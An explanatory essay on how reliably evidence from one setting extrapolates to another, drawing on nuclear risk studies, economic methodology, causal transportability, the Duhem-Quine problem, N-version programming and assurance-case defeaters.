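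Estimates by some of the study's defenders fit the record less well. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than 4 times too low. If that applied to core melts, the most likely rate would be less than 1 in 100,000, and there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of even one core melt in America. The report did agree with the Lewis panel that the range of uncertainty was too narrow, and estimated that it should be 13 times wider.

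### When is a partial list good enough?

An incomplete list can still show people what to repair. The Reactor Safety Study found that the largest contribution to the risk of a core melt in one of the two reactors it examined came from a problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction. By 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem in the reactors that had it. The repair was worth making even if the fault trees left out other dangers, because the valve problem was real regardless. Hospitals use their lists in the same way. *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow* identifies 264 failure modes in a new kind of radiotherapy and discusses ways to reduce 82 of them.

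A partial list also gives a rough order of importance, although a large omission can change it, as with the third pump. In 1989 the NRC published a draft update of the old study, covering five plants. According to the final version, a core melt at Peach Bottom, one of the two original reactors, was several times more likely to begin with a fire than with a failure in the plant's own equipment. The Lewis panel was right to worry that the first study dismissed fires too easily.

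Engineers can use the same trees to judge real events. If an emergency pump turns out to have been broken for months, they can recalculate the risk with that pump out of action. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the nuclear industry, describes this use in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. *Book Review*, an essay on a history of reactor regulation by the NRC's official historian, attributes much of the gradual improvement in nuclear safety to better measurement of risk. An official historian may favour his employer's methods, but the check valves are a concrete example.

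This defence assumes that people can recover from the failures they missed and learn from them. The accident at Three Mile Island ruined an expensive reactor, but it released little radiation, and engineers elsewhere could retrain operators and improve their instruments. If the first unlisted failure kills a great many people, adding it to the list afterwards does little to make up for those deaths.

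It also assumes some experience to learn from. When the Lewis panel wrote its report, the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years, without a core melt. The chance of such a record is 86 percent if melts happen once in 2,000 reactor-years and 98.5 percent if they happen once in 20,000, so it was little help in telling the two rates apart. The panel accepted that experienced engineers can often estimate how likely a familiar part is to fail. It was more worried about estimates for events nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the core.

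No power reactor's pressure vessel has ever burst, and if one did, the emergency pumps might be unable to keep the core covered. Designers therefore do not usually provide a separate safeguard against a burst. They rely on the steel being tough enough and on inspectors finding any crack before it grows too large.

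## What must be known before a theory is applied to a new situation?

Engineers test the toughness of a pressure vessel's steel by breaking small samples of it. They can't break the vessel, so they need a reason to think its steel will behave as the samples did, even after years of heat and radiation. Every extrapolation raises the same problem. In economics, it became part of a long argument about whether a theory's assumptions need to be true.

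### Friedman's falling ball

In 1953 the American economist Milton Friedman published *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay replying to critics who thought economic theory was unrealistic. Economists often assume, for example, that firms work out which price would earn them the most money, but few managers do this. Friedman answered that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions come true, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He even claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions".

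One of his examples was the law of falling bodies. An object that falls for *t* seconds covers a distance of

½ × *g* × *t*²

where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula assumes that there is no air. But if you drop a baseball ten metres from a roof, it lands after about 1.4 seconds, almost exactly as predicted, and you don't have to decide first whether the air around the building is thin enough to count as a vacuum.

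If you drop the same ball from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, the formula gives 43 seconds. The real fall would take about three minutes, because air resistance soon stops the ball from speeding up. Friedman accepted that a theory should come with a statement of the circumstances in which it works, and he thought people learned these from experience. That is reasonable once someone has tried such a drop, but the first person to try it has no experience to rely on.

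The economist Thomas Mayer made this objection in general terms in *The domain of hypotheses and the realism of assumptions* (1999). He argued that Friedman's principle needs qualifying because we often have to decide whether a theory applies to a case where nobody has tested its predictions. We then look mainly at whether its assumptions fit the new case as well as they fitted the cases where it succeeded.

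In another of his examples, Friedman said that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the equations of motion and solves them in his head. He doesn't, but the predictions are good on an ordinary table. If the balls were twice as heavy as usual on one side, a player who really solved the equations could adjust at once, while one who had learned by practice would miss. The same false assumption would then give bad predictions.

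Mayer's test is a comparison, so it doesn't require the assumptions to be strictly true. But the falling ball suggests that the test needs some care. The assumption that there is no air is, if anything, closer to the truth at 30,000 feet than on the roof, since the air there is less than half as dense. The prediction still fails for a ball dropped from that height because the ball has time to reach a much higher speed, and air resistance increases roughly with the square of the speed.

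What we need to compare is therefore the claim that the air makes no noticeable difference to the fall. The philosopher Alan Musgrave would call this a negligibility assumption. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, traced Friedman's position to a failure to distinguish three kinds of assumption, and "assume there is no air" could be any of them:

| Kind | What "assume there is no air" would mean | What someone must find out about a new case |
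|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | The air has too little effect to matter | How large the effect of the air would be |
| Domain | The formula applies only in a vacuum | Whether there is any air |
| Heuristic | We leave the air out for now to keep the mathematics simple, and will put it back later | Whether anybody has put it back |

Friedman's remark about unrealistic assumptions is most plausible for negligibility assumptions, since a theory that can safely ignore a great deal is powerful. It is wrong about domain assumptions. For example, if an economic theory applies only to markets where buyers know every price, and no such markets exist, the theory applies to nothing.

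The tested cases may need checking too. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, distinguished the assumptions that generate a theory's predictions from auxiliary assumptions about the conditions of a test. He argued that if the auxiliary assumptions are false, any result of the test carries less weight. If a formula passed its tests on the roof in a strong updraught, that success would be a poor reason to trust it elsewhere.

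### Bismuth and wax

Mayer and Musgrave leave open how anyone could know that an assumption fits a case nobody has examined. The philosopher John Norton gives a general answer in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021). He thinks that facts about the subject in question determine which inductions, or inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones, are good. Philosophers have long looked for rules that separate good inductions from bad ones, but Norton thinks no such rules hold universally.

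In a paper of 2003 he compared two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C. Therefore all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C. Therefore all samples of wax do.

Melting a few samples gives good grounds for a conclusion about the melting point of all bismuth but very poor grounds for one about all wax, even though the two inferences have the same form. Samples of a chemical element such as bismuth generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Beeswax melts in the low sixties, and the carnauba wax in car polish melts at over 80 °C. Three melted pieces of bismuth are therefore better evidence about the next piece than three hundred melted candles from one factory are about the wax in the next shop.

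Norton's main example in the book is Marie Curie's conclusion about radium chloride. She had only a tiny sample, but she described its crystal form as a property of all radium chloride. She could do so because chemists had already learned that a substance generally crystallises in one characteristic form.

The word "generally" matters in both cases. White phosphorus melts at 44 °C, while red phosphorus, which is the same element, does not melt at ordinary pressure and turns to vapour at over 400 °C. So the fact about elements has exceptions, but chemists can tolerate them because they know the cause, which is that the atoms of some elements can join up in more than one way. They can check for that without listing everything else that might be odd about a sample.

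Chemists also learned by induction that elements are uniform, so one might object that Norton has only moved the problem. He responds in a separate volume, arguing that facts from different parts of science support each other, like the stones in an arch. Whether or not that satisfies philosophers, someone with a new lump of bismuth can rely on the uniformity of elements because it rests on far more evidence than three melted samples.

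Norton applies the same standard to probability. He thinks probabilities work very well in some subjects, but that anyone using them in a new subject must show that the facts there justify it. This resembles Hempel's complaint that the theory of magnetism contains no probability of an air current.

If Norton is right, extrapolating requires one or two well-supported facts that cover both the source and the target. Chemistry has unusually many such facts. Nobody has established anything similar about rats and people, or about two countries, which often differ in ways that matter. The obvious remedy is to study the target.

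### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a trial in one country shows that free bed nets treated with insecticide reduce malaria. People hang the nets over their beds, and fewer of them get bitten at night. To find out whether free nets would work in another country, its health minister needs to know whether people there would hang them up and whether doing so would prevent malaria. But if she could establish both, she would have her answer without the trial.

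To use evidence from the source, we have to know that the target is similar in the relevant ways. If finding that out means learning how the target itself would respond, the evidence from the source is redundant. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised it in 1996 in a book about animal experiments, and Daniel Steel developed it in 2008.

The circle is a problem for both broad views about when to trust a theory. Someone who wants a complete list of the differences between two countries would have to study the second so thoroughly that a trial in the first would add nothing. Someone who wants supported assumptions can avoid this only if partial knowledge of the second country is enough to support them.

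*Models and mechanisms*, a paper about extrapolating from animals to people, says that any account of such extrapolation must explain both how it can be justified when the animal and the human differ in ways that matter, and how anyone could tell from limited information about humans that the animal is a suitable model. The paper proposes a method called comparative process tracing, which Steel also defends. His best-known example is a poison in mouldy food.

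### Rats, mice and mouldy grain

Aflatoxin B1 is a chemical that some moulds produce on stored grain and nuts. It causes liver cancer in a number of animals, but rats get tumours from very small amounts, while mice can eat much more without harm. People who had eaten contaminated food also had more liver cancer than usual, but many of them were infected with hepatitis B, which is a major cause of the disease. Researchers could not feed aflatoxin to volunteers to find out whether it causes liver cancer in people.

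Comparative process tracing has two steps. Scientists first work out how the cause produces its effect in the animal, stage by stage. For aflatoxin, a simplified version is:

aflatoxin → reactive compound → damaged DNA → mutations → cancer

The liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that binds to DNA. Mice are resistant largely because they have an enzyme that quickly neutralizes this compound. Rats normally lack an effective form of that enzyme. So scientists knew of at least one step where species differ.

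Scientists then compare animals and humans only at the stages where a difference is likely. The best stage to compare is a late one through which the whole effect has to pass, which Steel calls a bottleneck. In this simplified version, damaged DNA is a bottleneck. If aflatoxin damages human DNA in the way it damages a rat's, then any differences in the earlier stages don't prevent the damage, so scientists don't have to examine each of those stages.

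This seems to escape the circle. The human evidence shows that the poison reaches DNA, and the rat experiments show what happens after that. Neither would be enough alone. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers did escape the circle. Still, combining the two kinds of evidence makes sense, because it let the researchers use experiments on rats that they could never have done on people.

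The method still assumes that the poison has no other important route that bypasses the bottleneck, and that the stages after the bottleneck are alike in rats and people. If human cells repaired this kind of damage much better than rat cells, a comparison at the damaged-DNA stage would not show it. Scientists decide where differences are likely by looking at how the species they have studied differ, so they could miss a peculiarity found only in humans. In effect, they rely on a short list of stages and a closure assumption about the rest. That assumption is much more modest than "rats and people are alike", and they can test it further by looking at a later stage, such as the mutations in human tumours.

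Steel's method also supports only a qualitative conclusion. Finding the same damage in both species is a good reason to think that aflatoxin can cause cancer in people, but a food inspector cannot determine from that finding how much aflatoxin is acceptable in a bag of peanuts.

### Nets that nobody has used

The philosopher Donal Khosrowi thinks comparative process tracing is promising but won't help the health minister much. People had been eating aflatoxin for a long time, and some of them had liver cancer. Scientists wanted to know whether the aflatoxin had caused the cancer, which Khosrowi calls attributive extrapolation. The minister wants to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet, so her country has no record of it to examine. Khosrowi calls this predictive extrapolation.

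Economists would normally look for evidence of the mechanism in statistics. If nets work as they did in the trial, people who have been given a net should be more likely to have one over their bed, and people with a net over their bed should have less malaria. But if nobody has ever handed out nets in the minister's country, nobody there has received or hung one, so there is no variation to study, however good the data.

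She could hand out some nets and see. That would give her the answer directly, which is the circle again. (She could try them in one village before paying for a national programme. This is sensible, but she then has to extrapolate from the village to the country.)

Khosrowi suggests that she look at parts of the mechanism separately. Her staff could catch local mosquitoes and test whether the insecticide kills them. They could also ask people what they would do with a free net. In some places people have used bed nets for fishing, and might well admit they would do it again. But people can also mislead interviewers, because they overestimate how conscientious they will be or hope to be given something. Asking them what their neighbours would do may get a more honest answer.

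She can learn something about her own country from these checks, but she still needs the trial to learn how far malaria would fall. The checks also cover only one thing at a time, and someone has to think of each one. A minister who had never heard of people fishing with bed nets might not ask about it. An open question such as "What would you use this for?" would help, because the answers can include a use that wasn't on her list.

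In a later paper, *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) treats the circle as a matter of degree and proposes four conditions for success. The conclusion must be about what we wanted to know, have adequate support, and turn out to be accurate enough, and the evidence from the source must have made enough difference to it. To check the last condition, the minister can imagine that the trial had found that nets do nothing. If she would still expect them to work in her country, the trial hasn't influenced what she believes, though it may have made her more confident, which counts for something in Khosrowi's account.

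The last condition differs in kind from the others. If the minister learned so much about her own country that she no longer needed the trial, she could still make her decision well, and the only loss would be the cost of the trial. That loss matters to governments and charities that pay for expensive trials in the hope of using the results everywhere. But someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction should care much more about how well the evidence supports it.

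### From Los Angeles to New York

Computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out exactly what one has to assume to carry the result of a trial from one population to another. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that most writing on the subject consists of "threats", explanations of what may go wrong. They wanted "licensing assumptions", conditions under which the result would carry over. They suspect that researchers prefer threats because listing them looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites attack. As a result, researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

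Their main example is a trial of some treatment in Los Angeles. Doctors want to know what it would do in New York, where people are older on average. The formula for New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is a person's age group. The asterisk marks New York. "do(x)" means that somebody gives people the treatment, as in a randomised trial, rather than observing people who chose it themselves. Σ_z means adding up the results for all the age groups. P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of the outcome for treated people of a given age in Los Angeles, and P\*(z) is the proportion of New Yorkers who are that age.

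Suppose that there are only two age groups and the outcome is recovery from an illness. These figures are invented:

| | Recover without treatment | Recover with treatment | Share of Los Angeles | Share of New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50% | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Older | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% |

In Los Angeles, the proportion of people who recover with treatment is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

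Without treatment it is 44 percent, so the treatment adds 24 percentage points. For New York, we keep the recovery rates and change the weights:

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%

The same calculation gives 38 percent without treatment, so the treatment should add 18 percentage points in New York. Applying the Los Angeles result unchanged would have given 24.

The formula requires data on New Yorkers' ages but no trial in New York. However, it assumes that New Yorkers respond to the treatment just as Angelenos of the same age do. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), by the same two researchers, states a stronger version of this assumption, that the cities differ only in factors that affect people's ages.

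Pearl and Bareinboim write such assumptions as a diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, for instance from age and treatment to recovery. A small square with an arrow to "age" means that something makes the ages in the two cities differ. Whoever draws the diagram adds a square for every variable that might work differently in the target. Leaving out a square means assuming that the variable works the same way in both places. If every variable had a square, the Los Angeles trial would be no help in New York.

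The diagram also shows which differences are harmless. New Yorkers may have many reasons for being quicker to ask their doctors for the treatment. These reasons don't need to be listed if they affect only who gets treated, because the trial assigned treatment at random and the question is what the treatment does once someone has it.

Adjusting for a difference can even make a prediction worse. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers recorded language proficiency but not age. Proficiency tends to improve with age and has no effect on the illness. In an extreme case, using the figures above, all the older people in Los Angeles are proficient and none of the younger ones are. The treatment therefore adds 10 points for proficient people there and 30 for the rest. A second city has the same mix of ages, but everyone there learned the language early and is proficient. If we put proficiency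 into the formula as *z*, it predicts a gain of 10 points. The true gain is 24, the same as in Los Angeles, because the gain depends on age and the two cities have the same mix of ages.

If proficiency had differed because the second city's residents really were older, it would have been a mistake to leave the result unadjusted. When age is unrecorded, the two situations can produce identical data, so researchers can't tell them apart by statistics alone and have to know why the cities differ.

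### One difference too many

Now suppose that half of the older people in New York take a heart medicine. The medicine alone doesn't affect recovery from the illness, but it reacts badly with the treatment, and only 10 percent of people who take both recover. Nobody in the Los Angeles trial was taking the medicine.

Among older New Yorkers who get the treatment, half recover at the old rate of 40 percent and half at 10 percent, which averages 25 percent. The result for the whole city is

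0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%

| Gain from treatment in New York | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people | +30 points | +30 points |
| Older people | +10 points | −5 points |
| Everyone | +18 points | +9 points |

Although every number that went into the formula was correct, the overall benefit is half what the doctors expected, and the treatment harms older people as a group.

People who ask for completeness have this case in mind. A single omission spoiled the result, and nothing in the calculation revealed it. But the doctors did not need a list of every difference between New York and Los Angeles, because nearly all of those differences have no bearing on how people respond to this treatment. They needed one claim to be true, that people of the same age respond alike in both cities, and it was false.

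Listing the medicine would not have fixed the prediction either. A doctor who thought of it could have divided older people into those who take the medicine and those who don't. The formula then requires results for treated people in Los Angeles who take the medicine, and the trial included none. She would have learned only that she could not predict the result for patients who take it. That is still useful, because she could leave those patients out until somebody had studied them.

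Pearl and Bareinboim admit that their method relies on researchers knowing enough to judge where two populations may differ. Khosrowi objects that this asks for a lot. The method shows which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not how to find evidence for the assumptions, and he thinks such evidence is often hard to get without running into the circle. He gives the example of extra lessons for struggling pupils. The lessons might help pupils get more out of school in one place, but in another, classmates might look down on anyone who needs them, and the pupils might lose confidence and do worse. Counting how many pupils in each place have extra lessons would not reveal that the lessons have opposite effects.

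The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to people who extrapolate without a formula. Doctors who trust that the Los Angeles result will hold in New York are also assuming that nothing like the heart medicine interferes, and they are less likely to notice that they are assuming it.

Before treating anyone, the doctors could try to check that people of the same age respond alike. Comparing recovery rates among untreated people would not reveal the problem in this example, because the medicine does its damage only in combination with the treatment. The figures from Los Angeles predict that 38 percent of untreated New Yorkers will recover. If only 25 percent did, the doctors would know that something was wrong, but they would find exactly 38 percent. Like the minister's malaria statistics, the comparison cannot show an effect that has not happened yet. Prescription records would be more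 useful, because they would show that many older New Yorkers take a medicine that nobody in the trial took. A laboratory could then test how the two drugs interact before any patient received both.

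## How can one assumption be tested apart from the others?

The doctors in New York had one doubtful claim to check, that people of the same age respond alike. Most predictions depend on many claims. When such a prediction fails, at least one of the claims must be false, but the failure doesn't show which.

### Two planets off course

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was departing from its predicted path. They had calculated the path from Newton's laws, the masses of the known planets, and a closure assumption that no other body pulled noticeably on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England both blamed the closure assumption and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

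Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted orbit. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet as the cause, and several people thought they had seen it, but it doesn't exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. This time Newton's law was wrong, although the evidence had looked much the same as it did for Uranus.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had described the difficulty in 1906. If a theory *T* and assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ together imply a result, and the result doesn't happen, all that follows is

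not (*T* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ)

If a prediction based on a theory and nine assumptions fails, there are 1,023 possible combinations of false statements among those ten. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

The problem matters most to those who think a modest set of supported assumptions is enough. They need support for each assumption, but a successful prediction seems to support only the whole set. Two errors may cancel out in the source but not in the target. People also blame the wrong assumption when a prediction fails, as nearly everyone who wrote about Castle Bravo did for decades by blaming lithium-7.

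### The fallen pendulum

In *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum*, a two-part story by the researcher John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong, physics students calculate that a pendulum will take about 3.6 seconds to swing back and forth. When they try it, the stand tips over and the pendulum falls to the floor. The students claim to have strong evidence against Newtonian mechanics. When the professor explains what went wrong, they accuse him of making excuses after the fact.

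The professor replies that they used many separate claims to get 3.6 seconds, and asks which of them failed. The students split into groups. One group finds that the floor pushed on the weight, a force missing from their diagram. Another finds from the video that force equalled mass times acceleration throughout, and that gravity still accelerated the weight at 9.8 metres per second squared. A third reports that the string went slack and its upper end moved. A fourth checks the mathematics and finds no mistake. The students conclude that the general laws held, and that the errors were in their description of this pendulum.

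One student still objects that they decided which claims had failed only after looking at the details. The professor answers that every such prediction comes with an unstated second one. If the period isn't 3.6 seconds, then one or a few of the assumptions are wrong, probably about the string or the forces and probably not *f* = *ma*. That second prediction can also fail. It could fail even when the first succeeds, for example if the period were 3.6 seconds but the string turned out to have been slack.

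This is a good answer if the professor would have ranked the assumptions that way beforehand. A reader commented that any normal student, if asked in advance, would say that a falling stand would tell us little about the period of a pendulum. Someone else suggested asking students elsewhere who hadn't heard about the accident. That would fairly test the worry about hindsight, and it is close to what Lange required of anyone who blames a disturbance.

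The parable is easier than most real cases because everyone already knows that Newton's laws work for pendulums. Le Verrier's ranking was just as reasonable, and it was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. In a footnote, Wentworth admits that his students' follow-up experiments go unusually well. Real follow-up experiments often produce surprises, which then have to be investigated in the same way. Another commenter thought that psychology and sociology involve too many assumptions for anyone to identify them all.

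### Two routes to one number

The group that measured the forces on the pendulum had to avoid the easiest method, which is to measure an acceleration and multiply by the mass. If they had used it, the next group would have found that force equals mass times acceleration whatever the pendulum did.

In his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*, the American philosopher Clark Glymour argued that scientists can test one part of a theory by using other parts to calculate the quantities they need from their measurements. This counts as a test only if some possible measurements would have contradicted the part they are testing. Glymour called this bootstrapping, because scientists use the theory to test itself.

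Suppose a student wants to know *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. She can drop a ball from a height *h* and time the fall, *t*. She can also let a pendulum of length *L* swing and time one complete swing, *T*. According to Newtonian mechanics,

*g* = 2*h* / *t*²  and  *g* = 4π²*L* / *T*²

If she drops the ball ten metres, it takes 1.43 seconds. A pendulum 3.2 metres long takes 3.59 seconds. Both formulas give 9.8. The two calculations depend on different assumptions, apart from those about her instruments:

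| Assumption | Falling ball | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| The air hardly slows the ball | Needed | |
| The pendulum swings through a small angle | | Needed |
| The top of the string stays still | | Needed |
| The stopwatch keeps good time | Needed | Needed |
| The tape measure is accurate | Needed | Needed |

Now suppose she pulls the pendulum 45 degrees to one side before letting go. Each swing takes about 4 percent longer, and the pendulum formula gives 9.1, while the ball still gives 9.8. She can narrow the possible causes to the assumptions that only one of the calculations needs, which are in the first three rows of the table. She can check each one separately, and the disagreement disappears if she uses smaller swings.

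A second pendulum would have been much less useful. According to the formula, a pendulum a quarter as long should swing in half the time. If she pulled that one 45 degrees to the side too, its swings would also take 4 percent longer, so the ratio of the times would still be two to one. Her formula would pass the test, and she would go on believing that *g* is 9.1.

The method can't reveal an error that affects both calculations equally. If the stopwatch runs 5 percent slow, both give 10.9, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. She would have to check the stopwatch against another clock.

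When the results differ, she also has to be careful about ruling out the shared assumptions as the cause. Both measurements depend on her reactions, but one can be far more sensitive to them. Suppose she always presses the button a tenth of a second late at the end. That would reduce her answer from the falling ball to 8.5, because the fall takes less than a second and a half. It would hardly change her answer from the pendulum if she timed 20 swings together.

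### Models that agree

Sometimes scientists can't measure the quantity and have only models. The American biologist Richard Levins faced this problem in ecology, where every manageable model of a population leaves out a lot. In 1966 he proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications.

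An example that philosophers often use, though it isn't Levins's own, concerns spraying an insecticide that kills both a pest and the insects that eat it. Let *V* be the number of pests and *P* the number of predators. In the simplest model,

growth of pests = *V* × (*r* − *aP*)
growth of predators = *P* × (*baV* − *m*)

Here *r* is how fast pests multiply without predators, *a* is how effectively each predator hunts, *b* is how well predators turn food into young, and *m* is the predators' death rate. Both populations stay steady when both brackets are zero, so *P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/(*ba*).

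Suppose *r* is 0.2 per day and *m* is 0.1. If the spray kills an extra 0.05 of each species per day, *r* falls to 0.15 and *m* rises to 0.15. The number of predators then falls by a quarter and the number of pests rises by half, so spraying has made the farmer's problem worse. This happened in California in the 1940s, when a scale insect that ladybirds had controlled for decades returned after citrus growers sprayed DDT.

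The model is crude because it lets pests multiply without limit if there are no predators. A better one would slow their growth as they run out of leaves. But this changes only the first equation, and the number of pests comes from the second, so spraying still raises it by half, provided there are enough leaves to feed that many. This is Levins's kind of evidence, since two different models predict that spraying increases the number of pests.

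The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticised this reasoning in 1993. If we know one of the models is true, anything they all imply is true. But usually we know that every one of them is false, so their agreement may come from a shared false assumption and be no evidence about insects.

Both models above share the assumption that predators don't interfere with each other. Suppose instead that they fight over nesting sites, which raises their death rate from *m* to *m* + *sP*, where *s* is twice *a*. The steady number of pests is then (*m* + 2*r*)/(*ba*). The top of this fraction is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 before spraying and 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 afterwards, so the spray now reduces the pests by 10 percent. A scientist could have tried many ways of limiting the pests' food without discovering this.

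Levins replied that his models were meant to share a core of plausible assumptions and differ only in the details he was unsure about. If the result follows from the core together with every acceptable version of the details, it follows from the core alone. This is correct, but it requires another complete list, this time of the acceptable versions. Agreement between models is good evidence that the assumptions they differ on don't matter, but it isn't evidence for the assumptions they share.

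### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers have tested whether programs written separately to solve the same problem fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer becomes the output. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a million.

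Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California completed the task. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, gave them 15 sample inputs with the correct answers, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

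The programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But the failures came together much too often:

| | Expected if the programs failed independently | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Tests on which three or more programs failed | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

The expected numbers follow from how often each program failed on its own. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

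Programs from different universities still failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of those too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. That is true in pure mathematics, but the cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by less than 0.0002, so a computer that rounds its numbers may treat the two angles as equal. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them might be 0 degrees but forgot that it might be 180. The researchers had already used an earlier version of the specification to remove ambiguities, and they didn't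 think the specification caused the faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make similar mistakes.

Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the longest program was only about 1,000 lines. But the most experienced in this kind of programming also made some of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained that some supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed the experiment. It is strong evidence that independence should be checked before it is assumed, but only weak evidence of how far other programs would depart from independence.

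A second program can still be useful. About four-fifths of all the failures happened on tests where the other 26 programs were right, so a comparison would have exposed them. Random testing of compilers with Csmith worked on the same principle. But, as with the reactor's two pumps, multiplying the failure rates would make the whole system look much more reliable than it is. The question is practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than those written by 27 students.

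### Looking for defeaters

Safety engineers working on a nuclear plant or an aircraft may write a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The top-level claim might be "this drone can safely complete its mission". Smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the smaller claims.

A defeater is a specific reason why some part of such an argument might not hold. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. Suppose engineers claim that a drone's battery will last for an eight-minute flight, and their evidence is the charge it used in two flights of one minute:

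| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A strong wind will drain the battery faster |
| Undermining | The evidence | Nobody calibrated the battery monitor |
| Undercutting | The step from one to the other | Two short flights don't show how the battery behaves on a long one |

Engineers can test each claim in turn by asking what could make it false. They can refute each such possibility, called a defeater, for example by calibrating the monitor. They can change the system or the argument, perhaps by fitting a bigger battery. Or they can openly accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable.

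In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed basing confidence entirely on this process. They took the idea from Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that people should establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. In their method, now called eliminative argumentation, engineers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to rule out everything that could make it true. They can then report their progress as a pair of numbers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that 8|10 would mean engineers have resolved eight of the ten defeaters (reasons for doubt) in the argument.

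The second number counts only the defeaters that somebody thought of. A lazy team that raises three doubts and resolves them all scores 3|3, which looks better than the 40|42 a careful team might score. There is little evidence about how well the method works in practice. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems, used it for a certification in 2018 and reported that it "certainly appears" to make safety cases more honest. The company had some basis for comparison, since auditors had accepted earlier safety cases that it wrote in other ways, but it was judging its own work.

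### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI in California, prefer to argue positively that a system is safe and to use defeaters to attack that argument. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask that the smaller claims in each step guarantee the larger one, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". Engineers who argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard on a list also need to claim that the list is complete, and to support that claim with its own evidence. In effect, they have to write down the closure assumption wherever they use one.

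They also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. Suppose a report says that a system passed 100 tests. An unreliable system will also pass 100 tests sooner or later, if nobody counts the failures in between. One measure of the strength of evidence *e* for a claim *c* is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

where P(*e* | *c*) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. For "passed 100 tests", both chances are close to 1, so the measure is about zero. Now change the evidence to 100 passes in a row. A system that fails once in 1,000 tests would manage this 90 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 20 would manage it 0.6 percent of the time. The measure rises to 0.99, which is nearly the maximum.

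Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, work through the case of an electrician who has installed a light. He argues that it works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. He also needs the claim that these are the only things to consider. A critic attaches a defeater to that claim: the parts may be fine now and fail next week. Until someone deals with this, the software that keeps track of the argument marks the claim as unsupported, and therefore also the conclusion that the light works. The electrician can partly answer by showing that the bulb is an LED, which lasts a long time. But he has said nothing yet about how long the switch and wiring will last, so he has to extend his argument to cover the future. (He might also mention power cuts, which the published example leaves out.)

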